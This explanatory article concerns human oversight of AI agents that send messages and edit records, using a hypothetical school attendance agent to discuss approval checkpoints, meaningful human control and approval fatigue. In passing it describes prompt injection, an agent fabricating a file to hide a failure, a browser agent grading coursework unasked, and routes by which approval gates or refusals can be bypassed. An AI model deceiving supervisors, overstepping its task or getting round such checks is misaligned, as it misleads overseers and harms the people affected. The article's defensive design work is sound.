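# Human oversight of AI agents that send messages and change data across apps

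## What does an AI agent do across apps, and what is there to supervise?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by acting in other software, not only by producing text. Agents now read mail, send messages, edit records and make purchases through accounts that people and organisations connect to them. Human oversight of agents is how people direct this work, check it, stop it and correct its results. Policies commonly require an agent to work "under human direction". The supervisor is the person responsible for directing the agent's work and able to change or stop it. Whether an agent is in fact under human direction depends on what the supervisor knows about its actions, which of them the supervisor decides, and what the supervisor can still do when one goes wrong.

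### How an agent works

Chatbots and most current agents run on the same kind of large language model, a program that generates a continuation of the text it receives. A chatbot's output is a reply on a screen, and nothing more happens until a person acts on it. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, a guide for university staff, illustrates the difference with email. A user might ask a chatbot to write a message, but can ask an agent to draft it, send it and monitor for replies.

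Developers surround the model with software that can carry out its requests. This software gives the model the user's task and a list of tools, such as a mail search or a calendar. The model generates a plan and then a tool call, which is a single request to another program, such as "send this email" or "change this record". The other program carries out the request and returns a result, such as a list of messages, a confirmation or an error. The surrounding software adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next call. This repeats until the task is finished, the run reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person stops it.

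Ordinary office automation also sends messages and changes records, but a programmer fixes its steps in advance. An agent's later steps depend on what its earlier calls return, so the person giving the instruction has not seen the list of actions that will follow. Incoming text can also redirect the work, because a model may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction (security researchers call this prompt injection). A supervisor can still intervene, because every action exists as a written request before another program carries it out. The software can hold that request at an approval checkpoint until a person allows or refuses it.

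A person may notice a chatbot's wrong answer and discard it, but an agent can act on its mistake. *AI Agents*, a June 2026 advisory from the University of Kansas, lists deleted files, changed grades and incorrect messages as examples, and adds that the damage often happens before the user can intervene.

### Agents in use in December 2026

Personal agents of this kind reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta announced Muse for US users on 8 September, with one free and two paid tiers, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and pay for goods, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

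Fewer people use Muse regularly. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that about a quarter of the people who had set Muse up were using it daily. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the same figure and lists connecting the agent to email and calendars as a popular use. None of the reports gives the number of these users who let Muse send mail as well as read it, which would matter more for supervision.

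OpenAI's competing product, Dots, came out on 29 September for subscribers on expensive plans. On 2 December the company extended it to the $20-a-month plan and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user has given it access to. Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. An employer on that plan may therefore have agents at work before anyone has decided who supervises them.

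Both companies advertise agents that start work unasked. OpenAI's example is a dot that finds a lower price for a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale, which gives Meta a commercial interest in completed purchases.

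### Accounts, permissions and shared interfaces

An agent reaches other software mostly through connected accounts, which are user or organisation accounts that it has permission to use. The agent's requests to a mail service or records system usually look like requests from the account's owner, and the recipient of a message sees the owner's name.

When connecting the account, the owner sets a permission scope that limits what the agent may do with it. Muse's users, for example, choose whether it can only read their mail or also send mail on their behalf. They can change this access or disconnect a service at any time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Axios describes much narrower Muse permissions that cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time. For shops that do not take Stripe's checkout service, the payments company issues Muse a single-use virtual card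 that works only for the purchase the user has approved.

An agent that works through a web browser often has no such limits. It clicks and types in a session where a person has already logged in, so it can do whatever that person can do on the site. The University of Missouri System repeats an account in which Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, entered the teaching platform Canvas and started grading work and writing feedback without being asked. The account is second-hand but technically unsurprising, since a teacher's login includes the power to grade.

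Developers once had to write a separate connection for each pairing of agent and app. Shared interfaces have removed most of that work. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under the protocol, a small program attached to an app lists the tools it offers, with a description of each and the details it needs, and any agent that follows the protocol can call them. An attendance system might offer one tool that lists absences for a date and another that sets the reason for an absence. Dots connect to "over 4,000 apps" through plugins, according to OpenAI's launch post, quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026). When apps are this easy to add, the range of things an agent could do may grow faster than its supervisor's understanding of it.

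A scope also restricts only the kind of action an agent can take. An agent with permission to send mail can still send the wrong message or write to the wrong parent, so a person or a system has to judge each action.

### Reading, writing, and reaching people outside

Some tool calls only read information, while others write, which means they change something by sending, editing, deleting, booking or paying. When a dot works in the background without a request from its user, OpenAI gives it only read-only tools. An agent limited to reading cannot send a family false information or overwrite a pupil's file, but reading still carries risks. The University of Kansas warns that agents may pass student records or financial data to external companies, and an agent that reads incoming mail is open to prompt injection.

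When an agent sends a message or changes data, it matters whether the effect stays inside the organisation. A colleague who finds an odd entry in a shared calendar can ask about it or delete it. A parent, customer or supplier who receives a message has no access to the system behind it and will reasonably take it as the organisation's word.

Sent messages and changed records go wrong in different ways. Once a message arrives, the recipient has a copy and may act on it within minutes. Some mail services delay sending for a few seconds so that the user can cancel, but after that the only remedy is a second message, which doesn't undo the first. But users tend to find out about bad messages because recipients complain.

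The organisation still controls a record after an agent changes it, and staff can quickly restore the earlier value if the system has kept it. But a record change has no recipient to complain about it, so other staff and programs go on relying on a false entry until someone happens to look. Staff therefore need to check messages mostly before the agent sends them, but they can do much of the checking of record changes afterwards, provided that the system logs the old values and someone reads the log.

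Some actions both change data and send a message. Adding a parent to a calendar event usually emails them an invitation, and some records systems send an alert whenever an entry changes. A supervisor who has allowed "record updates" may have allowed messages to outsiders without realising it.

### A morning in a school office

In a hypothetical school of 900 pupils, the attendance officer supervises an agent connected to three accounts. It can read records and enter reasons for absence in the attendance system, read and send messages from the office's account, and read and book time in the staff calendar. The agent must match each morning's absences with messages from families, write to families who have not been in touch, record the reasons families give, and arrange a meeting about any pupil who has missed ten days in the term. One morning, 54 pupils are absent.

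| Time | What the agent does | Kind of call | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | Starts its daily run | None yet | Direct: change the instruction or cancel today's run |
| 9:16 | Lists the 54 absent pupils (1 call) | Read | Check: has a teacher submitted a register late or wrongly? |
| 9:17 | Fetches messages from families, which appear to explain 36 absences (1 call) | Read | Check: compare some messages with the agent's reading of them |
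| 9:19 | Enters a reason for those 36 pupils (36 calls) | Write, inside | Stop the batch partway; correct entries later |
| 9:24 | Looks up a contact for each of the other 18 (18 calls) | Read | Check: is this the right adult for this child? |
| 9:26 | Messages the 18 families (18 calls) | Write, outside | Check wording and recipient first; stop any message not yet sent |
| 10:30 | Fetches replies from 11 families (1 call) | Read | Direct: have a colleague telephone the 7 who are silent |
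| 10:31 | Enters 11 more reasons (11 calls) | Write, inside | Stop the batch; correct entries later |
| 10:35 | Fetches term totals and finds 3 pupils at ten days (1 call) | Read | Check: do the totals rest on correct entries? |
| 10:36 | Reads the calendar and books 3 meetings (6 calls) | 3 read, 3 write, inside | Direct: decide whether a meeting is the right response; correct a booking |
| 10:38 | Invites the 3 families (3 calls) | Write, outside | Check the invitation; stop it before it goes |

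The morning comes to 96 tool calls. Of these, 25 read and 71 write, and 21 of the writes go to families.

Suppose a mother writes, in one of the early messages, that her daughter is at her father's this week and she does not know whether he is bringing her in. The agent counts this as an explanation and enters "family has informed the school". The entry is one of 36 and looks like the others. As a result, the daughter is not among the 18 pupils whose families get a message at 9:26, and no one at the school asks where she is. The officer could correct the record in seconds but has no particular reason to open it.

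Suppose another pupil's contact details are out of date, and the first adult listed is a parent whom a court has barred from receiving information about the child. At 9:26 that parent learns the child is not in school. The officer may hear of this within the hour and can correct the contact details, but cannot take the information back. In both cases the agent has stayed within its permissions and followed its instruction.

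### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person approves each of the agent's actions before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. Both terms are familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty's 2012 report for Human Rights Watch distinguished weapons that need a human to initiate the action from those whose action a human can abort, and used "out of the loop" for weapons that act with no human involvement.

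If the attendance officer were in the loop for every write, they would have 71 requests to approve that morning. At ten seconds each, the approvals would take about twelve minutes, but the officer would have little time to open the mother's message and think about it. At a minute each, they would take an hour and eleven minutes, which might defeat the purpose of having an agent. An officer on the loop avoids the queue but has to act quickly. The 18 messages at 9:26 could all leave in under a minute, so an officer who spots the wrong recipient on the third can at best stop the remaining 15. The University of Kansas in effect asks for this kind of supervision when it tells staff to monitor agents closely and stop them as soon as they make unintended changes. It also observes that mistakes often take effect before anyone can intervene, which makes this kind of supervision demanding.

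Current products use both arrangements, depending on the action. Muse asks its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, but lets lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has already authorised them. Meta also gives users a full record of what the agent has done and plans to do. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that companies and schools build within ChatGPT, with an optional approval step for actions such as editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event. Administrators of the business and education versions can also control which tools and actions each group of users can use. The attendance officer could thus approve the 21 messages and invitations and only watch the 50 changes to records and calendars. The officer would be on the loop for those changes only if they were actually watching, so first opening the log on Friday would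 not count for changes made on Monday.

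## When is a person really directing an agent?

A school could describe any of these arrangements as "under human direction", including the one in which the officer first opens the log on Friday. People use the phrase to mean at least three things: that a person started the task, that a person approved each step, or that a person set the limits of the work and can see, change and answer for the result. Whether the same morning's work in the attendance office counts as directed depends on which meaning is used.

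### Starting, approving and setting limits

If starting the task is enough, the attendance agent works under human direction all year. The officer wrote the instruction and scheduled the daily run in September, and every tool call since then follows from that decision. Both of the morning's errors, the false entry in the girl's record and the message to the parent barred by a court, would count as directed. So would overreach, which is an action that goes beyond the task even if each permission the agent used was valid. For example, if the agent found a complaint in the office inbox and answered it, the reply would count as directed because the officer started the run.

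The same test excludes some work that a person does control. When one of OpenAI's dots finds a lower price for a television, no person started the task, but the user still decides whether the dot requests a refund.

Requiring the officer to approve each step is much stricter, and it lets the officer stop obviously wrong actions, such as sending a message containing another child's name. The morning's two errors are harder to see. The request to change the girl's record would show only her name, the date and a routine reason. Unless the software displayed her mother's message beside it, the officer would have no reason to reject the request. The message to the barred parent would have ordinary wording and a name from the school's own records. An officer who didn't know about the court order would approve it, and the school could then truthfully say that a person had authorised the disclosure.

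Approval also covers only the actions an agent proposes. If the agent decides not to send a message, such as the one that should have gone to the girl's family, the person overseeing it sees no request.

*Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post about university services, describes a similar difficulty with an imagined system for student enquiries. The system reads a student's message, assigns a category and a priority, drafts a reply and suggests a service. A member of staff then sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer the case, but the system has already selected the facts they see. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written justification, a reviewer with dozens of cases waiting has a strong reason to approve.

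In the remaining sense of the phrase, the officer sets limits in advance, can see what the agent did and on what basis, can change the result, and is accountable for it. Some governments already ask for much of this. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) requires each agent in the New South Wales public service to have a named owner, monitoring, audit logs and clear escalation paths. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* to its technical standard accepts agents that run autonomously with a human on the loop, and the government also requires agencies to make people accountable for the resulting decisions.

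Suitable limits could prevent both of the school's errors. The officer could let the agent record a reason only when a family clearly gives one, and have it refer every other message to the office. The officer could also let the agent send messages only to contacts that staff have cleared. The restriction on contacts is more dependable, because ordinary software can check a name against a list even when nobody is paying attention. The agent itself has to judge whether a message clearly gives a reason, and it has already misjudged the mother's message.

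Harm can still get through the limits because the officer will not foresee every error, may not open a false entry even when able to, and cannot change a message once it is sent. Limits therefore have to be combined with some approvals and some checking. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) identifies three oversight practices for agents: auditing after the event, monitoring in real time, and steering. A supervisor who sets limits but does none of these has only taken more care in starting the task.

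### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers had worked on a similar phrase, "meaningful human control", before agents of this kind existed. In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners and many governments agreed that people must keep such control over the use of force, but they had no detailed account of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one. It argues that being in the loop is not enough, since a person may have too little information or too few options to affect what matters.

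In the theory of moral responsibility developed by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people control an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot go into the street to help someone fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and derive two necessary conditions.

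They call one of these tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Good results are not enough to show this, because it must also be true that the system would have acted differently if the reasons or facts had been different. They take this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with an image classifier that successfully told wolves from huskies. Researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

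The attendance agent may have the same defect. Suppose it treats any message from a family about an absence as an explanation. This works on most mornings because most such messages do explain the absence, and 35 of the 36 entries are right. But the agent is not responding to what matters to the school, which is whether a responsible adult knows where the child is. The school can test for this by taking a real message, changing the one detail that should matter, and checking whether the agent's entry changes.

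*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the account to agents. It distinguishes proximal tracking, roughly whether an agent follows a person's immediate instructions, from distal tracking, roughly whether it serves the purposes behind them. An agent can follow the instructions exactly and still fail to serve the purposes. The officer wanted to find missing children and told the agent to write to families who had not been in touch. The girl's mother had been in touch, so the agent followed the instruction by leaving her out, but this did not serve the officer's purpose.

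The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation can fail this condition even when everyone means well. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen in a school if the supplier knows that its agent misreads ambiguous messages and expects staff to check, while the officer accepts responsibility for the register but believes that the agent reads messages well.

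Neither condition requires anyone to approve individual actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can be in control at a distance in space and time, and that responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, as a drunk driver's does to the decision to drink. In the school, the deputy head who chose the agent and set its limits might satisfy the tracing condition.

They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and pursue bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is culpable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports a contrary argument that a system is not under meaningful control at all if it responds only to whatever happens to move its user. The 2018 position is more useful for an organisation's policy because it separates who is directing the agent from whether they are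 directing it well. For example, a head teacher who has the agent record doubtful absences as explained, to improve the school's figures, is certainly directing it.

### What the supervisor needs

Tracking is a property of the system, and someone far from the screen can satisfy the tracing condition. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the individual overseer. They see reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and argue that a person is an effective overseer if and only if they meet four conditions.

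*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A person who can only watch lacks it, and so does a person who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The officer's stop button is also a pseudo-option if all the morning's messages go out before anyone can press it.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. The knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but it may have to extend well beyond the software. For example, the attendance officer needs to know about court orders, which may be in a safeguarding file that the officer has no right to open.

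*Self-control* means that the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing autonomous vehicles where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. An attendance officer who reviews entries while answering the telephone has a similar problem, because the calls draw their attention away from the entries.

A supervisor has *fitting intentions* when they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Conflicting duties can undermine these intentions. For example, if the school judges the officer by how few absences remain unexplained at ten o'clock, the officer's figures improve each time the agent accepts a doubtful message as an explanation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot prevent bad intentions, but a satisfying and motivating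 job may make good ones more likely.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A school that denies the officer knowledge or power therefore also weakens its grounds for holding the officer responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. This fits the theory, but how responsible people feel is only indirect evidence of how well they would prevent a crash.

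Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of it a given setting requires. They list 16 factors that help or hinder it, from training to time pressure, and acknowledge that many of these links still need to be tested. Some factors can both help and hinder. Having to account for their decisions may make supervisors more attentive, but a supervisor who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

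An organisation needs both accounts. An attentive officer cannot make up for an agent that responds to the wrong facts 36 times before half past nine. An agent that tracks the school's reasons well today may also stop doing so after a software update, and only an officer with knowledge and power would notice.

### How agents can wear down their supervisors

Most of what a supervisor needs depends on how companies build agents. In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that developers neglect these needs. They write that developers measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and leave oversight to users. Interfaces display instructions to review and double-check but give users almost no means of doing so. Users must pursue their own goal, judge each request for permission, keep the agent's whole plan in mind and foresee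 side effects, all while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. After many routine requests, many users develop approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them.

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work damages the abilities it requires. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are for the rare moment when it fails. An attendance officer who has not read families' messages for a year may no longer know which families tend to write ambiguously.

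In studies of language models, people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. In another study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity in brain recordings. Agents can also make checking harder, for example by fabricating a file to hide that they failed to find the real one.

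Finally, Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users will then examine the summaries even less.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Decades of research on automation support the claim that operators lose skill and awareness when they only monitor. The evidence on language models is newer, and much of it concerns chatbots, essays and programming. It also mostly measures the effects of *using* AI, and an officer who reads each message closely is doing something different from a student who has a chatbot write an essay. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility and give no measured case of it. However, their criticism of current interfaces does not depend on the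 loop, and it applies directly to an approval request that leaves out the mother's message.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and for the organisations that deploy agents. Developers could design software that asks supervisors to record their own view before seeing the agent's, or that groups related actions so that a person can judge them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers find them. They could also choose reviewers who do not benefit from approval. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

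Some argue that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a plan is under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail, and supervisors of office agents have had little time to adapt so far.

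### Can a requirement for oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, has a more fundamental objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that, on the evidence, people cannot perform the oversight assigned to them. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because a nominal human check reassures the public and lets suppliers and agencies avoid responsibility for harm. Green still held this view in 2025, when the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* quoted him as saying that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

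In the school, a supplier might know that its agent misreads about one message in 36 and add a contract term requiring staff to review every entry. The agent would still make the same errors, but the officer would now be responsible for catching them. Reassured by the term, the governors may approve a purchase they would otherwise have refused. On Green's view, the requirement has then done harm, even if the officer catches an occasional error. Green was writing about government algorithms, many of which produce a score or recommendation for an official to consider. His objection is stronger for agents, because they take many more steps and carry them out themselves.

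Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators identified errors made by automated systems, but describe the overall evidence as mixed. That alone would not reassure a school, which needs to know whether its own officer can catch this agent's errors on a busy day.

The best reply to Green is to accept most of his case but allow oversight where an organisation has shown that the conditions for it hold. His evidence shows only that naming a reviewer is not enough to make a system safe. Green similarly proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight, and submit both to public review before adoption. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system. If a school cannot show that its officer would notice a false entry, it should decide whether to use the agent as though no one were checking. It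 might then restrict the agent to drafting, or keep the task with staff.

Green's worry still applies, because an organisation can also fill in a list of conditions without thinking and use it as an excuse. The defence is to choose questions that require someone to test something or produce a document.

### Conditions an organisation can test

An agent is under human direction in a sense that meets these objections when its organisation can answer yes to each of the following questions. Where the answer is no, the organisation needs to fix the problem or stop the agent from taking the actions affected.

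| Condition | Question | How the school could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Is there one named person who understands what the agent can do and accepts that they answer for it? | Ask that person to describe two ways in which it could go wrong |
| Limits | Has that person set down what the agent may do, may not do and must refer? | Read the limits and try an action outside them |
| Response to reasons | Does the agent act differently when a fact that should matter changes? | Alter one detail in a family's message and compare the entries |
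| Knowledge | Can the supervisor see the evidence behind each action, and which cases the agent left out? | Open ten entries and look for the original messages; list the families it did not contact |
| Power | Does a stop or a refusal take effect before the harm does? | Press stop during a test batch and count what still goes out |
| Attention | Does the supervisor have enough uninterrupted time to judge what they must review? | Time a careful review and compare it with the rota |
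| Motive | Can the supervisor refuse or delay an action without damaging their own targets? | Check how the school measures the officer's work |
| Proof | Has the supervisor recently found errors that someone planted? | Plant several in a test run, including one ambiguous message |

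## How does an approval checkpoint work?

A supervisor's refusal can prevent harm only if the approval checkpoint holds the action until the supervisor decides. The effect of the decision depends on details supervisors rarely see: where the software applies its rules, exactly what an approval covers, and what the agent can still do after a refusal.

### From proposal to record

One of the 18 messages in the school office at 9:26 is addressed to a father, here called Mark Reed, whom a court has barred from receiving information about his son, Daniel. For this message, the model generates a call to the email tool that specifies the recipient, subject and text.

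The software around the model intercepts the call and checks it against rules that can allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a person. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks refusal rules first, then referral rules, then permission rules, and applies the first one that matches. If the school's software used this order, a rule refusing all messages to adults with a court restriction would apply even if a narrower rule allowed absence notices.

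OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers using its agent toolkit, describes what happens when a call needs a person's approval. The software records a pending approval instead of running the call, pauses the agent at the end of its turn, and returns a list of all pending approvals. The developer's application shows the list to a person, stores the decisions and resumes the run where it stopped. The pause can last for hours, because the software can save the run's state and shut down in the meantime. The person also doesn't have to answer everything at once. The officer could approve 15 of the 18 messages, and those would go out while the other three stayed on hold.

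When a person refuses an action, the agent receives a short text instead of a result, and the model generates its next step from that text. In Claude Code, the person can add a reason for refusing, and the agent continues with that reason in its context. A refusal without a reason usually ends the agent's turn.

The whole sequence looks roughly like this:

```
call    = next tool call from the agent
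action  = what the call would really do
          (address, full text, attachments, records it relies on)
verdict = check rules: REFUSE first, then ASK, then ALLOW
          (no matching rule = ASK)

if verdict is ASK:
    seal   = fingerprint(action)
    answer = show action to a named person, wait until deadline
             (no answer = NO)
    store answer, person, time and seal
    if answer is YES and fingerprint(action as it stands now) == seal:
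        verdict = ALLOW, once only
    else:
        verdict = REFUSE
        if answer is NO: also refuse other calls with the same effect

if verdict is ALLOW:
    run the action, store the result, give the result to the agent
else:
    store the refusal, tell the agent "refused" and why
```

The fingerprint is a short code that ordinary software computes from the full contents of the action. If one letter of the address changes, the code changes too.

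### Why the gate sits outside the model

A supervisor can also type "ask me before you send anything" into the agent's instructions. This often works, because models usually follow instructions. But the instruction only makes the model more likely to ask before it calls the email tool. If the model calls the tool anyway and the software has no rule about email, the message goes out. The model might make the call because it doesn't count a reply as "sending", or because it follows text in an incoming email instead. Anthropic says in its documentation that instructions shape what the agent tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

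Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products, 26 security add-ons and 59 academic papers as of April 2026. They describe relying on written instructions as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because an attacker may have misled the model that interprets them. They also found that how a rule is enforced tends to depend on who writes it. Ordinary users write sentences for the model to interpret, while developers and administrators write settings that separate software enforces. The attendance officer probably knows the families best, but the officer's rules would be the weaker kind unless an administrator turned them into settings.

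A school can test whether its agent has an approval checkpoint or only an instruction to ask first. Someone tells the agent to send a test message to a staff address without asking. If the message arrives, the school has only an instruction. The instruction is still worth keeping because it can cover situations that no setting describes, such as an ambiguous message from a family.

The rules for which actions need a person's approval should not depend on a model that reads the same incoming mail as the agent. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that hostile content could lead such a model to mark a risky request as low-risk. It recommends using fixed logic to make the decision. A model's risk rating is optional, and the fixed logic should check it.

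OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to place the approval check next to the tool that carries out the action. In OpenAI's toolkit, the general checks on incoming requests run only for the first agent in a chain, and the checks on final output run only for the agent that produces it. If an agent in the middle of the chain sends an email, neither kind of check runs. Microsoft has published an open specification for where such checks belong in an agent's work. It doesn't depend on any one agent framework, so an organisation might be able to keep its rules when it changes supplier.

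An approval checkpoint can be bypassed even when it runs outside the model. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, if an earlier rule allows a call, the function that asks a person for approval never runs. Suppose the school's supplier had put its search for court restrictions into that function, and an administrator later allowed all absence notices automatically. The notices would then skip both the search and the officer's approval, and the system would report no error. Anthropic advises developers to put such checks in an earlier step that runs even when a rule allows the call.

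### What a "yes" covers

Payment regulators have already defined what a person agrees to when they approve a transaction. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of the EU's rules on electronic payments, requires that the payer know the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and changing either makes it invalid. An email approval can work the same way if the approver knows the recipient, wording, attachments and personal data, and changing any of these makes the approval invalid.

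The approval screen must get its information from the action itself, rather than from the agent's summary, which might describe the email to Mark Reed as "absence notice to parent" when the email also contains a paragraph about Daniel's health. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) describe a checkpoint they built for agents that work in a web browser. Their software reads the recipient, amount or file from the form that the browser is about to submit, and ignores both the agent's description and the labels on the page. It shows these details in the browser's own interface, where the web page cannot alter them. It refuses by default, and it compares the action with the approved version again just before sending.

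The researchers tested the design in 24 scenarios with five language models. Between 68% and 100% of the attacks succeeded without the design, depending on the model, and none succeeded with it. Agents using the design completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The benchmark simulated the person who approves or refuses, so the result shows that the screen contained enough information to stop these attacks, but does not show whether a busy officer would read it.

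An approval can also go out of date even if the email doesn't change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes approval as a right to perform one action once, under the conditions in which the person approved it. In the paper's invoice example, an approval no longer permits the payment if someone later blocks the supplier. At the school, Daniel might walk in at 9:27 while the message about his absence is still waiting to be sent. The address and text would match what the officer approved, but the message would be false. Limiting an approval to one use also prevents duplicates if the mail service is slow to respond and the agent tries again.

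Attachments and links raise the same problem. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examined 542 saved changes to software projects. In 296 of them, the file that a person would have approved stayed the same while other files it depended on changed. The proportion could be very different for school emails, but an email that links to a shared document has the same weakness, because anyone with access can edit the document after the officer has approved the email. The fingerprint should therefore include the document, or the agent should attach a fixed copy.

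If every edit to Daniel's file cancelled the approval, the officer would have to approve the same message again because someone had corrected his bus route. The school therefore has to choose which changes should cancel approval for each kind of action. For an absence message, these might be changes to the register mark, the contact's details or any restriction on contact.

### What happens after silence or a "no"

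If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not run. OpenAI tells developers of security agents to block the action when a review times out, and AWS describes blocking as the typical fallback. Anthropic offers a mode for unattended agents that automatically denies every permission request.

Blocking absence messages until someone approves them can delay urgent news. If the officer is dealing with an injured pupil at 9:26, 18 families aren't told that their child is absent, and one of those children may be missing. AWS recommends routing such requests to a second reviewer. The school could pass unanswered requests to a deputy after ten minutes and put the families on a telephone list if the deputy doesn't answer either. The families would then still be contacted, even though the agent sends nothing without approval.

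A refusal has to cover the effect of a call as well as the call itself. Suppose the officer refuses the email to Mark Reed. The agent still has the task of contacting Daniel's family, so it might send a text message, or create a calendar event that automatically emails an invitation. OpenAI's toolkit lets a person refuse a tool for the rest of the run, but the refusal covers only that tool. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code rule against one command may not match when the agent calls the same program in another form, so the rule is not a security boundary. According to University of Vermont guidance, Claude Code can also reach files by two routes, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

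The simplest remedy for the school is a list of adults the agent may not contact. The software would check this list before any tool sent anything, and would add Mark Reed to it when the officer answered "no". Telling the agent "do not contact this adult by any means" would again be only an instruction, which the software would not enforce.

The record must also identify the person who decided, so a shared office login would make it much less useful. AWS recommends storing the reviewer's identity, the action, the decision, and the times of the request and response. With both times, the school can see how long each request was open, and whether someone approved 18 messages in 20 seconds. The agent must also be unable to respond to approval requests in the officer's place. If the requests arrive as links in a mailbox that the agent can open, it might be able to approve its own messages.

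### One action, a batch, a plan or a wider permission

An approval request can cover anything from one email to a whole category of future emails. Wang and colleagues found that in most products with approval checkpoints, requests cover single commands or calls. In some products and research systems, they cover larger units.

| What the person approves | Example in the attendance office | What the person can judge | Main weakness |
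|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The email to Mark Reed | The exact recipient and wording | 21 requests in one morning |
| A batch | All 18 absence messages | Differences between messages, and families missing from the list | One bad message among 17 good ones |
| A plan | "Write to families who have not been in touch, then book meetings" | Whether the approach makes sense | No names or wording to check yet |
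| A wider permission | Sending absence messages without asking for the rest of term | Whether this kind of message is generally safe | Covers messages that nobody has seen |

Payment law again offers a workable standard for batches. A company that pays hundreds of people at once may find it impractical to look at every name, but according to the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the payer must be able to check the full list, and the approval code must be tied to every payee on it. By this standard, the officer could approve all 18 messages with one click, as long as the officer can open each one and adding a nineteenth would cancel the approval.

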